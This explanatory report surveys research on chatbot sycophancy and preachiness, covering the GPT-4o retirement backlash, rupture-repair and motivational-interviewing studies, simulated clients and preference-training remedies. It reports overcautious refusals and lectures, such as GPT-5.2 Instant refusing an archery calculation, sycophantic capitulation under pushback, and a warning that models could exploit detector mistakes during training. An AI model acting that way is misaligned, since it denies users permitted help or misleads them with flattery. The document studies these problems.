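These figures can't show how many people objected to less agreement, because none of the categories covers being contradicted. Someone who missed being told they were right could have written about GPT-4o's empathy, which Wu counts as style, or about feeling safe with it, which Wu counts as trust. The figures also come from committed campaigners, since just 6,270 accounts wrote all the posts, about ten each on average.

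An earlier study of 1,482 posts, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), found signs of emotional attachment in 27 per cent and dependence on GPT-4o for work or other tasks in 13 per cent. About 6 per cent showed both. People in the second group described spending a lot of time learning the model's quirks and building routines around them, and one called the model's removal without notice a huge blow to business. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) draws on research on companion chatbots to interpret the protest as grief and not as a rational judgment about lost capabilities. That interpretation is hard to accept because, although some of the protest was grief, some users had lost a tool that worked for them.

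A few users had lost a source of criticism. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, paraphrases a user who relied on GPT-4o for sharp critiques of fiction. The user reported that GPT-5 made things up twice in one session and replied as if it had read a story that it clearly hadn't. This user is unlikely to have been asking for more flattery.

People also protest when they lose something familiar, even if nobody has disagreed with them. Wu cites research on the closure of the companion app Soulmate AI, in which some users understood the loss as a deletion and others as something like a death. TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* reported fury at OpenAI's plan to retire some of ChatGPT's voices, although a new voice can read out exactly the same answers.

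Other complaints are harder to classify. Many users called GPT-5 cold, and *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning over losing what felt like a friend. A less sycophantic reply may seem cold because it disagrees, or because it is shorter and drops the friendly remarks. To find out which, researchers would have to give users a version of GPT-5 that was as warm as GPT-4o but no more willing to agree than the original GPT-5.

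### What OpenAI restored and softened

Within about a week of GPT-5's launch, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to make it warmer. In October 2025 he said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and ChatGPT could be more like a friend again. Users could choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly", and later adjust its warmth and enthusiasm. Offering these settings is sensible if tone and agreement can vary separately, as they did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. But OpenAI's announcements of the settings don't include figures on whether a warmer ChatGPT also gives in more often.

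Even after GPT-4o returned, ChatGPT could switch users to another model mid-conversation. Wu notes that the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that this could happen when a conversation turned sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. People who had fought to get GPT-4o back could therefore lose it during the conversations they most wanted it for.

OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, this time with two weeks' notice. It said that newer models now had the warmth users had asked for, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. And 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users would be 800,000 people, far more than ever posted under the hashtag. Users protested again, partly because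 they found the newer model cold, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

Supporters were still campaigning to save GPT-4o in October 2026, eight months after the model was withdrawn, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). They were asking OpenAI to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that others could run it. OpenAI was about to withdraw the earliest version still available to developers. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported complaints from other users that ChatGPT still agreed too much, though the reporter's own five tests gave different results.

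OpenAI said that after an update, GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's most-used model, "should adapt more effectively instead of repeating its original approach" when users push back (The Decoder, *OpenAI says ChatGPT Instant now better understands what users actually want*). Such changes are hard to judge from a company's description. This one would fit a therapist who stops "headbanging" and finds a better way to explain a task, but also one who drops the task because the patient is annoyed.

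### Complaints about preachy models

OpenAI has also received complaints about unnecessary refusals and moralising introductions from GPT-5.2 Instant, according to *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the company's March announcement of a new version. The announcement included both versions' replies to the same messages.

One user asked for help calculating the trajectory of a very long archery shot. GPT-5.2 Instant began with a paragraph on why it couldn't help anyone hit a real target, then listed the safe things it could do. The newer model agreed to help and asked for the arrow's weight and the distance. Its reply dropped both the lecture and the refusal, so a user who preferred it might have cared only about getting the calculation.

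Another user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2 Instant opened with "you're not broken, and it's not just you". OpenAI calls this unhelpful, and says the model could sound overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about people's feelings. The man with the credit card might also find a chatbot overbearing if it told him to take a breath before explaining how interest works. Telling someone they're not broken assumes that they feel broken, even if they haven't said so. Counsellors who use reflective listening also guess at feelings, but they offer the guess so that the client can correct it.

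The newer reply still has some of the problem. It also says that there is usually nothing wrong with people who struggle to date in the city, and it ends by ruling out personal failure. It adds that dating there is harder for "high-quality people" who are thoughtful and emotionally deep, and tells the user that they tend to want authenticity and depth. OpenAI presents this reply as an improvement in tone, but it is more flattering than the older one. One pair of replies can't establish a trend, but it illustrates why a developer who reduces preachiness should also check for sycophancy.

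### Do people leave?

The evidence that preachy models drive people away is thin. Complaints show that preachiness annoys people, and companies evidently take the complaints seriously, but neither the GPT-5.3 announcement nor OpenAI's earlier admission of "overly cautious or preachy responses" gives any figures on users leaving.

There is slightly more evidence about less agreeable models. During the August protest, some Reddit users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. But some may have said so to put pressure on the company, and some may have resubscribed when OpenAI restored GPT-4o. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". A linked memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of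 the year. But Turley also said that OpenAI was facing its strongest competition yet, so even if growth had slowed, the reason could have been a better product from Google.

The April A/B test is still the best comparison because people used different versions over the same period. It suggests that people return more often to a more flattering chatbot. It doesn't show that disagreement drives them away, since the less flattering version was hardly argumentative. Engineers had also been trying to improve science, coding and memory at the same time, so some users may have come back because the chatbot remembered what they had told it.

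A company could tell these explanations apart by randomly assigning users to two versions of a model with the same tone, speed and memory, only one of which corrects users who are wrong. It would have to count how many people in each group were still using the model months later, and find out whether those who left had switched to a more agreeable chatbot or had got what they needed. OpenAI has the users and the equipment to do this. Its public accounts of the two episodes describe no such experiment, and even the return rates from April reached the public through employees.

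Public complaints are a poor measure of how many users leave because they come from people who still care enough to complain. Someone who finds a chatbot sanctimonious may use a different one next time without saying why. Therapists have the same problem with patients who stop coming, though they at least notice the missed appointments.

### Validation and updates over months of use

In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied people for longer than most experiments do. They interviewed 18 Americans who already used chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for emotional support at least weekly. Over six months, some also kept diaries for four weeks, joined focus groups or gave a second interview.

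Many participants in a study by Vecchione and colleagues had started by using chatbots for emails or schoolwork and drifted into talking about their personal lives. One woman said that after months of use, "it was going to validate me and tell me I was right" whatever she said. Another participant wished the chatbot "would fight with me a little bit more". Several had written standing instructions against flattery, and one compared restraining the chatbot to pulling on a leash. The researchers conclude that chatbots challenge users when told to, but then go back to validating them.

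These accounts suggest that people can grow tired of agreement, which a single session might not reveal. They don't show that the chatbots became more agreeable over time, since users may just have become better at noticing agreement. Everyone in the study was an active user when it began, so it excluded people who had already given up on chatbots for being too agreeable or not agreeable enough. One participant described being put off by attempts to prolong conversations. After learning that some companion chatbots use manipulative goodbyes, this person began to drift away from them.

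Some people found an update more upsetting than any disagreement. One man who had spent months building a romantic companion on ChatGPT said that OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o had "lobotomized" her, because she began telling him that they couldn't talk about certain things. He tried to recreate her on another service but got "a xerox of a Xerox". The refusals began when he lost the familiar personality, so even a detailed interview cannot show how much each one upset him.

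He also described something like withdrawal symptoms when he cut down on sessions that had lasted for hours. Research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that longer daily use was associated with worse outcomes, but this correlation may exist because lonely or distressed people talk to chatbots more. Still, a company would have been wrong to count this man's long sessions as a success.

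The participants who told their chatbots to push back had already noticed that the chatbots agreed with them too much. Vecchione and colleagues add that people find it hardest to keep making such corrections when they are distressed, which may be when they need them most. These corrections don't help someone like the man with the credit card, who thinks he is right and so has no reason to ask the chatbot to disagree.

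## How well language models repair ruptures and practise motivational interviewing

A chatbot that corrects people will annoy some of them, so it matters whether current models can detect this and how they respond. In September 2026, Lee and colleagues tested this by giving ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Thinking the 21 scripted conversations that the 22 clinicians had found hard to classify.

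### Recognising a rupture

All three models picked the intended category every time, while the clinicians did so 73.4 per cent of the time. The models were also far better at naming the exact marker. Gemini named it correctly in all 21 conversations, Claude in 20 and ChatGPT in 19.

The models had a big advantage, though, because Lee and colleagues adapted the conversations from the 3RS manual and included its definitions of the markers in the models' instructions. The test partly measured how well someone knew that manual. Clinicians who knew the 3RS at least moderately well matched the intended category 80 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the rest. Years of clinical experience made no significant difference.

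The intended label may also be wrong. One conversation was written to show a user telling stories to avoid the work of therapy, and all three models labelled it that way, but six of the seven clinicians who read it thought the user was rejecting the chatbot's suggestion.

Every conversation contained a rupture, so the test can't show how often a model would see hurt feelings in someone who only wants to check a calculation.

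### Repairs in a single sentence

Each model then chose one of the manual's ten repair strategies for each conversation and wrote the chatbot's next message. The clinicians rated these messages 2.99 on average, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 5 (most effective). Claude averaged 3.14, Gemini 2.95 and ChatGPT 2.88, but the overall difference between models fell just short of statistical significance.

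The most common complaint was that the models offered solutions too early. One clinician said moving on so fast left no chance to put the user's experience into words. In one conversation, the user wanted to explain more background, but the model kept recommending two sessions a week.

Clinicians also objected that the models assumed how a person felt instead of asking. One said a reply "just kind of assumes that this person's in a lot of pain". Other replies sounded scripted, and one clinician compared them to "a robot trying to be a therapist".

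Several of the clinicians also thought the replies were a reasonable first move after a rupture and better than they had expected from AI. Some said that none of the replies they saw would have made the rupture worse.

The clinicians thought the models advised too soon, but this may be partly because the models were instructed to write the ideal next message in one sentence. One sentence barely has room to acknowledge a complaint and suggest something, so a reply that does both will look rushed. The clinicians, by contrast, described their own repairs out loud and at any length, often as a sequence, such as validating the user, explaining something and then asking a question.

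Lee and colleagues found that clinicians used a wider range of repair strategies than the models, but the comparison was uneven because they let a clinician's answer count under several strategies and allowed the models only one per conversation. Gemini's most common strategy was changing the task or goal, which it did in 11 of its 21 replies, and ChatGPT's was validating the user's defensiveness, which it did in 10. Changing the task is sometimes the right repair, but of all the strategies it is the closest to giving in. The clinicians said the models often failed to explain the reason for a suggestion.

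Nobody rated the clinicians' own repairs, so the models' score of 2.99 has no human baseline. Clinicians often disagreed about the same reply, and a colleague's repair might also have scored about three. The raters knew they were judging AI, and eight of the 22 had a negative view of using it in counselling, while five had a positive one. These clinicians were lukewarm about the models' replies, but the study doesn't show that they would have preferred another clinician's.

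### When clinicians want the chatbot to agree

The clinicians were divided about agreement partly because they had different moments in mind. One said a chatbot seems not to be listening when it treats everything the user says as right. Another thought problems begin when it "just keeps agreeing" and the conversation makes no progress. A third noticed that some replies became warm only after the user had called the chatbot insincere, which looked to her like a frantic attempt at repair. Agreement is more dangerous for people with psychosis, because it could confirm a delusion.

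One counselling psychologist thought that being too agreeable can itself cause a rupture. She would tell a client that it was fine to stop for today, but that she wanted to come back to the subject another time. This lets the client put off the discussion without the therapist dropping her point. A chatbot could do the same with the decision about savings, though not with the card interest.

The rating scale measured only how effective a reply was, so it could not detect this distinction. A model that smoothly dropped every suggestion the user disliked might have scored well.

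### A simulated client with hidden feelings

A single reply also can't show whether a repair works, because the user never answers it. *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues*, released in November 2026, describes a simulator called ALLY in which the client does answer. One model, GPT-6 Luna, plays both counsellor and client in a session of cognitive behavioural therapy. It works like this:

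1. Before the session, ALLY works out what the client fears from a helper and turns this into three or four triggers. Each trigger is a kind of request, with one way of making it that hurts and another that doesn't. Marcus, 39, goes to the cinema alone and expects people to judge him for it. Asking him for details hurts if the counsellor presses him after he hesitates. It doesn't hurt if the counsellor explains why details would help and lets him choose how much to say.
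2. After each of the counsellor's messages, the simulator checks whether it touched a trigger. A partial hit causes a minor rupture. A clear hit, or any further hit during a minor rupture, causes a major one. The client's next reply then shows the strain, for instance by getting shorter.
3. The counsellor has no access to the client's hidden state or triggers. An observer on the counsellor's side has to detect the strain from the conversation.
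4. If the observer reports a minor rupture, the counsellor checks in for one turn. It may adjust the activity, ask what the client wants or invite a reaction.
5. If the observer reports a major rupture, the counsellor pauses the therapy for a repair in four parts. It points out the change in the client, explores what felt difficult, acknowledges its own part and agrees with the client on how to continue.
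6. The counsellor records any limits the client has set and revises the rest of the plan to respect them.

With ALLY's simulated client, being warm or slowing down does not count as a repair. Neither does validating the client and going straight back to the task while the client is still guarded, which is close to the "yeah of course… but" that made things worse in some recorded sessions. Justifying the earlier request doesn't count either. That rule seems too strict, since explaining the reason for a task often helped in Muran and colleagues' recordings.

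### Laura and the forgotten film

One complete session illustrates these rules. Laura, a 49-year-old daycare worker, forgot to bring a film she had promised the children. She thinks she is the worst instructor there and wants help judging herself less harshly.

The counsellor spends nine turns on what happened and how Laura felt, then asks which part of her job she would like to look at, such as planning activities. "I don't know," Laura says. "Maybe planning activities." Her hidden state has changed to a minor rupture, but the observer misses it. The counsellor asks what an instructor who plans well does, and she answers, "I don't know. Never mind. I'm probably just bad at this anyway." This time the observer reports a major rupture.

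The counsellor tells Laura that she seemed to step back, and asks how the exercise felt. Laura says she pulled away because they had moved from her self-criticism to doing her job better. The counsellor admits that it steered the conversation there. Laura asks to go back slowly to the day of the film, and to be consulted before any change of direction.

The counsellor had planned to have Laura describe better and worse instructors and place them on a line between two extremes. It keeps the line but puts the forgotten film at one end and "I'm the worst instructor there" at the other, and they look at how she gets from the film to that conclusion. By the end she can see how fast she makes the jump, though "I'm bad at this" still feels true.

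The rupture began when the counsellor asked a question that implied Laura ought to get better at her job, and she took it that way. A test that counted only explicit advice would have missed this, because the counsellor had given none.

Laura is also an unusually helpful client, because she explains clearly and completely what went wrong after being asked only once. Liz, the deferential patient who told her therapist "You're the doctor", was much harder to draw out.

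### ALLY's results

The developers ran 228 sessions. The observer detected 81.2 per cent of minor ruptures and 96.6 per cent of major ones within two turns, and raised a false alarm in 0.5 per cent of the exchanges without a rupture. The counsellor resolved 55 of 57 major ruptures and finished the planned work in nearly all sessions.

ALLY's simulated clients show strain through markers taken from the 3RS, and its developers acknowledge that this makes the strain easier to recognise than in real clients. ALLY also avoids disagreements between patients and observers about whether a rupture has happened, because the simulator determines when one occurs.

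When the simulated clients set limits during a repair, 75 of the limits concerned the manner of the work and 17 the task itself. This split comes from the simulator's rules, and isn't evidence that a chatbot talking to real people can keep its point and change only how it puts it. Each trigger has a hurtful manner and a safe one, so the clients were bound to complain mostly about manner. Under its rules, the counsellor also had to keep its technique unless a client refused an activity.

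The developers then removed repair from 100 of the sessions. An AI judge's score for counselling quality fell from 4.84 to 4.22 out of six, and its score for interpersonal skill from 3.83 to 3.41 out of five. When the developers kept repair but never revised the plan, the scores fell much less, to 4.66 and 3.76. The judge was again GPT-6 Luna, which had also written the conversations. A second model, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, also rated ALLY's sessions above those in five older sets of simulated conversations.

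Some drop was likely in any case, because a simulated client usually stays guarded when nobody addresses its hurt. The emotional ups and downs of the simulated sessions were slightly more realistic without repair, judged against 76 recordings of real demonstration sessions, though the difference could be chance.

Twenty licensed therapists gave mildly positive ratings to 20 episodes, using five-point scales on which 3 meant "moderately" plausible or appropriate and 4 meant plausible or appropriate. The clients' reactions scored 3.72 and the counsellor's responses during repair scored 3.54. The repair plan scored lowest, at 3.52, on an item that also asked about timing.

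These scores are higher than the 2.99 in Lee and colleagues' study, but the longer repairs may not be the reason. Different people answered different questions in the two studies, and the therapists saw only episodes in which the counsellor had got as far as revising its plan. They also had no human counsellor's repairs to compare with ALLY's.

### Models as motivational interviewers

Tests of motivational interviewing have a firmer standard because researchers already score human counsellors on how closely they follow the method. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) applied the usual scoring system to ten models at an addiction clinic in Bengaluru, India. The models date from 2025 or earlier and include GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3.

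The study used 96 conversations based on training videos and sessions recalled from memory, in which a psychiatrist had made the counsellor's lines as good as she could. It also used 34 recorded sessions with real patients. The models replaced the counsellor's lines one at a time, while the clients' lines stayed the same.

The ten models appeared never to advise or correct too soon. Coders found no confrontation, or any other behaviour contrary to motivational interviewing, in the 96 conversations. The three best models were then tested on the 34 recorded sessions. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in 26 of them, and the psychiatrist who had held the real sessions ranked first in seven.

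Jha and colleagues had refined their instructions until the models followed the method closely, so the results show what models can do when told to follow it, which may differ from what they do for an ordinary user. The patients' lines were also fixed as the answers they had given the psychiatrist, so a reply that would have annoyed a patient could not change what he said next. In another study that Jha and colleagues cite, GPT-4o held 45-minute conversations with actors under simpler instructions and scored 2.5 and 2.7 out of five, below the level that counts as fair.

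The scoring also rewards complex reflections, the kind of guess that clinicians complained about in the repair study. At least 96 per cent of the best models' reflections were complex, compared with 39 per cent of the psychiatrist's. One patient described seeing his father drunk at half past nine in the morning, then said that his father would gulp liquor neat. The psychiatrist asked whether the patient had wanted to avoid drinking like that himself. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, told him that it must have been "incredibly distressing" and had left him helpless and angry. The patient had said something similar a moment earlier, so the guess was fair, but Gemma had already made it twice.

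The psychiatrist's typical turn was seven words long, while the three models' ranged from 27 to about 46. The models still scored higher than the psychiatrist after Jha and colleagues deducted points for length. The researchers acknowledge that "yeah", which scores nothing, may sometimes be the better reply.

Two other psychiatrists tried to tell which of the 96 conversations had a model as the counsellor. They were right 56 per cent of the time, and would have done better by answering "AI" every time, since models wrote two-thirds of the versions they saw. The models therefore passed for a careful human in writing, but that human had unlimited time to write each line.

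### A chatbot for smokers

MIBot, a chatbot from the University of Toronto and the city's Centre for Addiction and Mental Health, has talked to real people. Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) built it by giving GPT-4o detailed instructions, as they describe in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*. They started with three lines telling the model it was a skilled motivational interviewer and should help smokers with their mixed feelings.

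With so little guidance, the model rushed. Clinicians who read test conversations saw it bring up smoking before it had built any rapport, and assume things about how much the person smoked. GPT-4o could evidently use the techniques of motivational interviewing, but it needed explicit instructions to wait. The final instructions forbid it to give advice without permission or start planning too early, and require it to return to drawing out the smoker's own reasons if the smoker becomes defensive.

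The team also had a second copy of GPT-4o check each reply for anything that explicitly encouraged the person to keep smoking, and MIBot rewrote any reply that failed. The check makes sense because a chatbot that draws out people's feelings about cigarettes could easily end up agreeing that smoking is a comfort.

Ali and colleagues tested the final version on 106 smokers recruited online, most of whom had little confidence that they could quit. Their average confidence was 2.8 out of ten before the conversation, 4.6 straight afterwards and 4.5 a week later. They also came to see quitting as slightly more important, but their readiness to quit did not increase significantly.

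The study had no control group. The researchers chose participants mainly for their low confidence, and people who give an unusually low rating tend to give a higher one next time, whatever happens in between. Participants were also paid and may have wanted to please. The team planned a randomised trial to address these problems, but no results appear to have been published by early December 2026. Such trials are scarce. *New Doc on the Block*, a review of AI systems that deliver motivational interviewing, found 15 studies, only three of them randomised.

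An automated coder judged 98 per cent of what MIBot said to be consistent with motivational interviewing, compared with 92 per cent in a collection of good human demonstrations. The smokers gave it 42 out of 50 for empathy, while nurses in an earlier study averaged 46. Although 92 per cent of the smokers enjoyed the conversation, only 66 per cent found it helpful.

One of MIBot's weak points was helping people make a plan. This may be because the team had told the chatbot to hold back on planning until smokers seemed ready. The typical conversation lasted 19 minutes, so some smokers probably left before reaching that stage. A chatbot can also give advice too late, at least for people who came for it.

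### Simulated clients who don't give in

Developers can't test every new version of a chatbot on large numbers of real clients, so many use a model to play the client. These clients tend to be too easy to persuade. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) criticises existing simulated clients for being overly compliant and describes a way to train more difficult ones. Sycophancy is a problem here too, because a model that tends to agree with users will also agree to give up smoking when it plays a client.

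Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, measured how much difference this makes. They turned transcripts of MIBot's conversations with smokers into 83 profiles, each with the person's reasons for quitting, reasons for not quitting and possible next steps. An ordinary simulated client gets the whole profile at once. Their new simulated client, Evoke-Sim, reveals at most one item at a time, and only if the counsellor asks about it.

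The client in Evoke-Sim won't discuss next steps until it has expressed both sides of its mixed feelings and then spoken mostly in favour of change. If the counsellor keeps asking for a commitment before then, the client disengages completely. If the counsellor argues, the client refuses to answer or gives a reason to keep smoking.

Zhu and colleagues tested three counsellors on both kinds of client. One was told to be confrontational, one was MIBot, and one was MI-Evoke, a version of MIBot made for this test. The table shows how often each counsellor got the client to commit to a next step.

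| Counsellor | Ordinary simulated clients | Evoke-Sim clients |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | 89% | 0% |
| MIBot | 94% | 23% |
| MI-Evoke | 100% | 99% |

Badgering ordinary clients worked nearly as well as listening to them. A developer who relied on these clients could conclude that a chatbot may lecture people freely.

MIBot hardly ever argued, so arguing doesn't seem to explain its 23 per cent. It listened well but failed to guide clients towards quitting: it got them to reveal 90 per cent of their reasons for not quitting but only 32 per cent of their reasons for quitting. The usual scores for motivational interviewing didn't reflect this failure, and with ordinary clients they were slightly higher for MIBot than for MI-Evoke.

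The two extreme results in the right-hand column are less informative than they look. MI-Evoke scored 99 per cent, but it had access to some of the signals that control the simulated client, including what stage the client had reached, so it could see part of what determined its score. The confrontational counsellor could hardly have scored above zero, because the clients were programmed to resist confrontation. Real people are less consistent, and in Miller, Benefield and Tonigan's trial, the drinkers whom counsellors confronted argued more but still drank less.

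Evoke-Sim may therefore overcorrect for ordinary simulated clients, which are too easy to persuade, by making its own too resistant. When real smokers talked to MIBot, they spoke in favour of quitting more often than against it, while Evoke-Sim's clients usually ended up leaning against change. A model trained on such clients would learn to follow the theory of motivational interviewing even where the theory is wrong.

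Neither ALLY nor Evoke-Sim includes a client like the man with the credit card, who is simply mistaken about a fact. It would not be hard to build one who starts out sure that he pays no interest and bristles at a lecture, but accepts the correction once the chatbot gets him to look at the right line of his statement. The test would have to record separately whether the chatbot kept to the right answer and whether he was still talking to it at the end. Researchers would also have to compare his reactions with those of real people who have just learned that they were wrong.

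## Training a model to hold its position without lecturing

Developers can use simulated clients to find out whether a chatbot gives in or lectures, but they still have to train it to do neither. They train most chat models partly on which replies people prefer, and someone in the middle of an argument may well prefer the reply that ends it.

### How giving in earns a reward

In an invented example, the man with the credit card has just told the chatbot that it sounds like his girlfriend, and raters compare two possible answers. One gives in and says the minimum payment is clearly fine. The other repeats, rather stiffly, that the bank charges interest. Sixty-five per cent of the raters prefer the first.

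Developers usually turn such votes into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the difference between two replies' rewards equal to the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Here 65 per cent prefer the reply that gives in, so its reward is higher by ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. If a better-worded correction reduces that share to 55 per cent, the difference falls to ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

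Even a small lead matters because training can magnify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of the process. Training multiplies the model's original probability of giving each reply by e^(βr), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here r is the reply's reward, and β is how hard the developers push the model towards high rewards. If the original model chooses each of the two replies half the time and β is 5, the results are:

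| Raters who prefer giving in | Reward lead of giving in | How often the trained model gives in |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.62 | 96% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 73% |
| 45% | −0.20 | 27% |

In this example, a better manner makes the model give in less, but it still gives in more than it did before training unless most raters come to prefer the firm reply. If the original model never gives in, training has no capitulation to amplify.

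Reward models often score replies that correct the user above replies that agree. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave agreement the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had an ordinary model write several replies to each question and kept the one that scored highest. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement earned the higher reward and reduced it on the others.

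Shapira and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. A rater may find agreement kinder, or may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore suspect that sycophancy gets worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, but they did not test this. In the credit card example, the man would be rating a correction of his own mistake. ChatGPT users also rate replies to their own messages when they press the thumbs-up button, and those ratings were part of the training behind the update rolled back in April 2025.

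### Changes of position between turns

A rater can also miss capitulation because it is a change from one reply to the next. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* gives the example of a user who plans to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The model explains the risk. The user calls it too cautious and tells it to confirm the plan, and the model then says that going ahead makes sense. Read alone, the second reply could look like respect for the user's choice, but the model has dropped its warning even though the user gave no new reason.

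The paper argues that preference training has no straightforward way to prevent this, because reward models score one reply at a time and, when a user is displeased, people prefer the reply that ends the displeasure. This is too pessimistic, because raters and reward models can read the earlier messages. A developer could tell raters to mark down any reply that changes position when the user gave no reason for the change. The argument is stronger when developers ask raters only which reply they like better, since raters then have little reason to check the earlier messages.

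In the paper's own test, users made a claim about a contested matter and then insisted on it without offering new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73 per cent of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81 per cent of 100. Human coders judged that Claude had a principled basis for 18 per cent of its revisions and had capitulated in 49 per cent. Other cases were mixed. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o were 11 and 62 per cent.

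The coders were told to record capitulation whenever the basis for a change was unclear. The paper calls its capitulation rates a lower bound, but this rule would, if anything, make them too high. Its overall score also suits contested values better than facts, because a reply earns no credit unless it acknowledges the limits of its own perspective. A chatbot that simply kept telling the man his bank charges interest could score zero. Both models did best on checkable claims and worst on personal and professional matters, so a developer who tests only factual questions may underestimate how often a model gives in when the subject is a quarrel.

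### How softly can a chatbot disagree?

The reward calculation gives developers a reason to soften corrections, because a more likeable correction loses fewer votes. But a user may not notice a correction that is too soft.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by requesting study materials or academic papers and including a false statement in each request. The models disputed the statement in 65 per cent of their replies across five languages, often indirectly, for instance by calling it "an oversimplification", and 29 per cent of all replies mixed disagreement with praise or confirmation. The replies averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three disputed the statement.

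The researchers then asked 300 people to rate the accuracy of the false statements before and after reading different kinds of replies. Among English and German speakers, only replies that explicitly called the statement wrong reliably corrected beliefs. Even then, English speakers rated the statements inaccurate 47 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent after an indirect correction. Among Chinese speakers, only affirmation followed by indirect disagreement produced a significant correction, so one style may not work in every language. The Chinese speakers were also more educated, which could account for some of the difference.

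The study didn't test explicit corrections that also acknowledge the user, because the models rarely wrote them. The reply recommended for the man with the credit card is a correction of this kind. The experiment supports keeping the reply's correction plain, but it can't show whether the sympathetic opening helps.

### Editing the preference data

The most direct remedy is to write pairs of replies in which the preferred one keeps a correct answer when the user pushes back, and to train the model on those pairs.

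Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model towards the preferred reply in each pair without a separate reward model. Some pairs trained the model to keep a right answer when a user suggested a wrong one, and others trained it to correct a wrong answer when given a reference note with the evidence.

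Training a model to withstand pressure often made it worse at accepting evidence, and the reverse was also true. When Llama 3.1 was trained to withstand pressure, the share of right answers it abandoned on a set of fact-checking questions fell by 33 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected when shown evidence fell by 54 points. When it was trained to accept evidence on mathematics problems, the share of wrong answers it corrected rose by 15 points, but the share of right answers it abandoned under pressure rose by 12 points.

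Training on both kinds of pair worked better. On questions about little-known people and works, the share of right answers that Llama 3.1 abandoned fell by 47 percentage points, and the share of wrong answers it corrected rose by 14. But no model improved at both skills on all four sets of questions. Qwen3 abandoned only 17 per cent of its right answers before training, and the pairs meant to make it firmer made it give in more often on all four sets. A developer should therefore check how a model behaves before trying to correct it.

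Other results also suggest that training can make a model too resistant to correction. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had first got wrong, with a simulated user tentatively suggesting the right answer. Models trained to imitate non-sycophantic replies accepted only 27 to 47 per cent of these suggestions. In a test where users suggest only wrong answers, this tendency to reject suggestions may look like firmness.

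### Rewarding right answers

Another remedy is to reward the model for being right, whatever the user thinks of the reply. This works best where a program can check the answer. The model then gets no reward for wrongly agreeing that the bank charges no interest, but is still rewarded for changing its answer when the user has found a real mistake.

The same 2025 paper proposes a method called SMART, which uses reinforcement learning to improve how a model reasons about a user's suggestion. Models trained with SMART accepted between 65 and 80 per cent of correct suggestions and resisted wrong ones better than the alternatives. One model accepted slightly more correct suggestions when simply asked to reason step by step than when trained with SMART, but it resisted wrong ones poorly. A model can use extra reasoning to find arguments for whatever the user has just said.

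Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply endorses a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. In the invented example with two replies, the penalty would have to cancel the agreeing reply's lead of 0.62, or 0.20 if the correction were better worded. So tact and penalties can work together, because the penalty can be smaller when people like the correction more.

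This penalty is only theoretical, although Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. It needs a reliable way to detect both the user's false belief and the model's agreement with it. If the detector mistook a true belief for a false one, the model would lose reward for agreeing with someone who was right. Shapira and colleagues warn that the model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training, especially since it is hard to tell neutrality from mild endorsement.

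Models built for extended reasoning tend to be steadier when challenged. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine of them, now superseded, with eight objections in a row, ranging from "Are you sure?" to insults and claims of expertise. Eight of the nine were more consistent than GPT-4o, but they varied widely. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, wavered at least once on 30 of the 621 questions it had first answered correctly, while Claude 4.5 wavered on 347 of 664. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was among the most effective objections for every model, and claiming to be an expert was generally the least effective.

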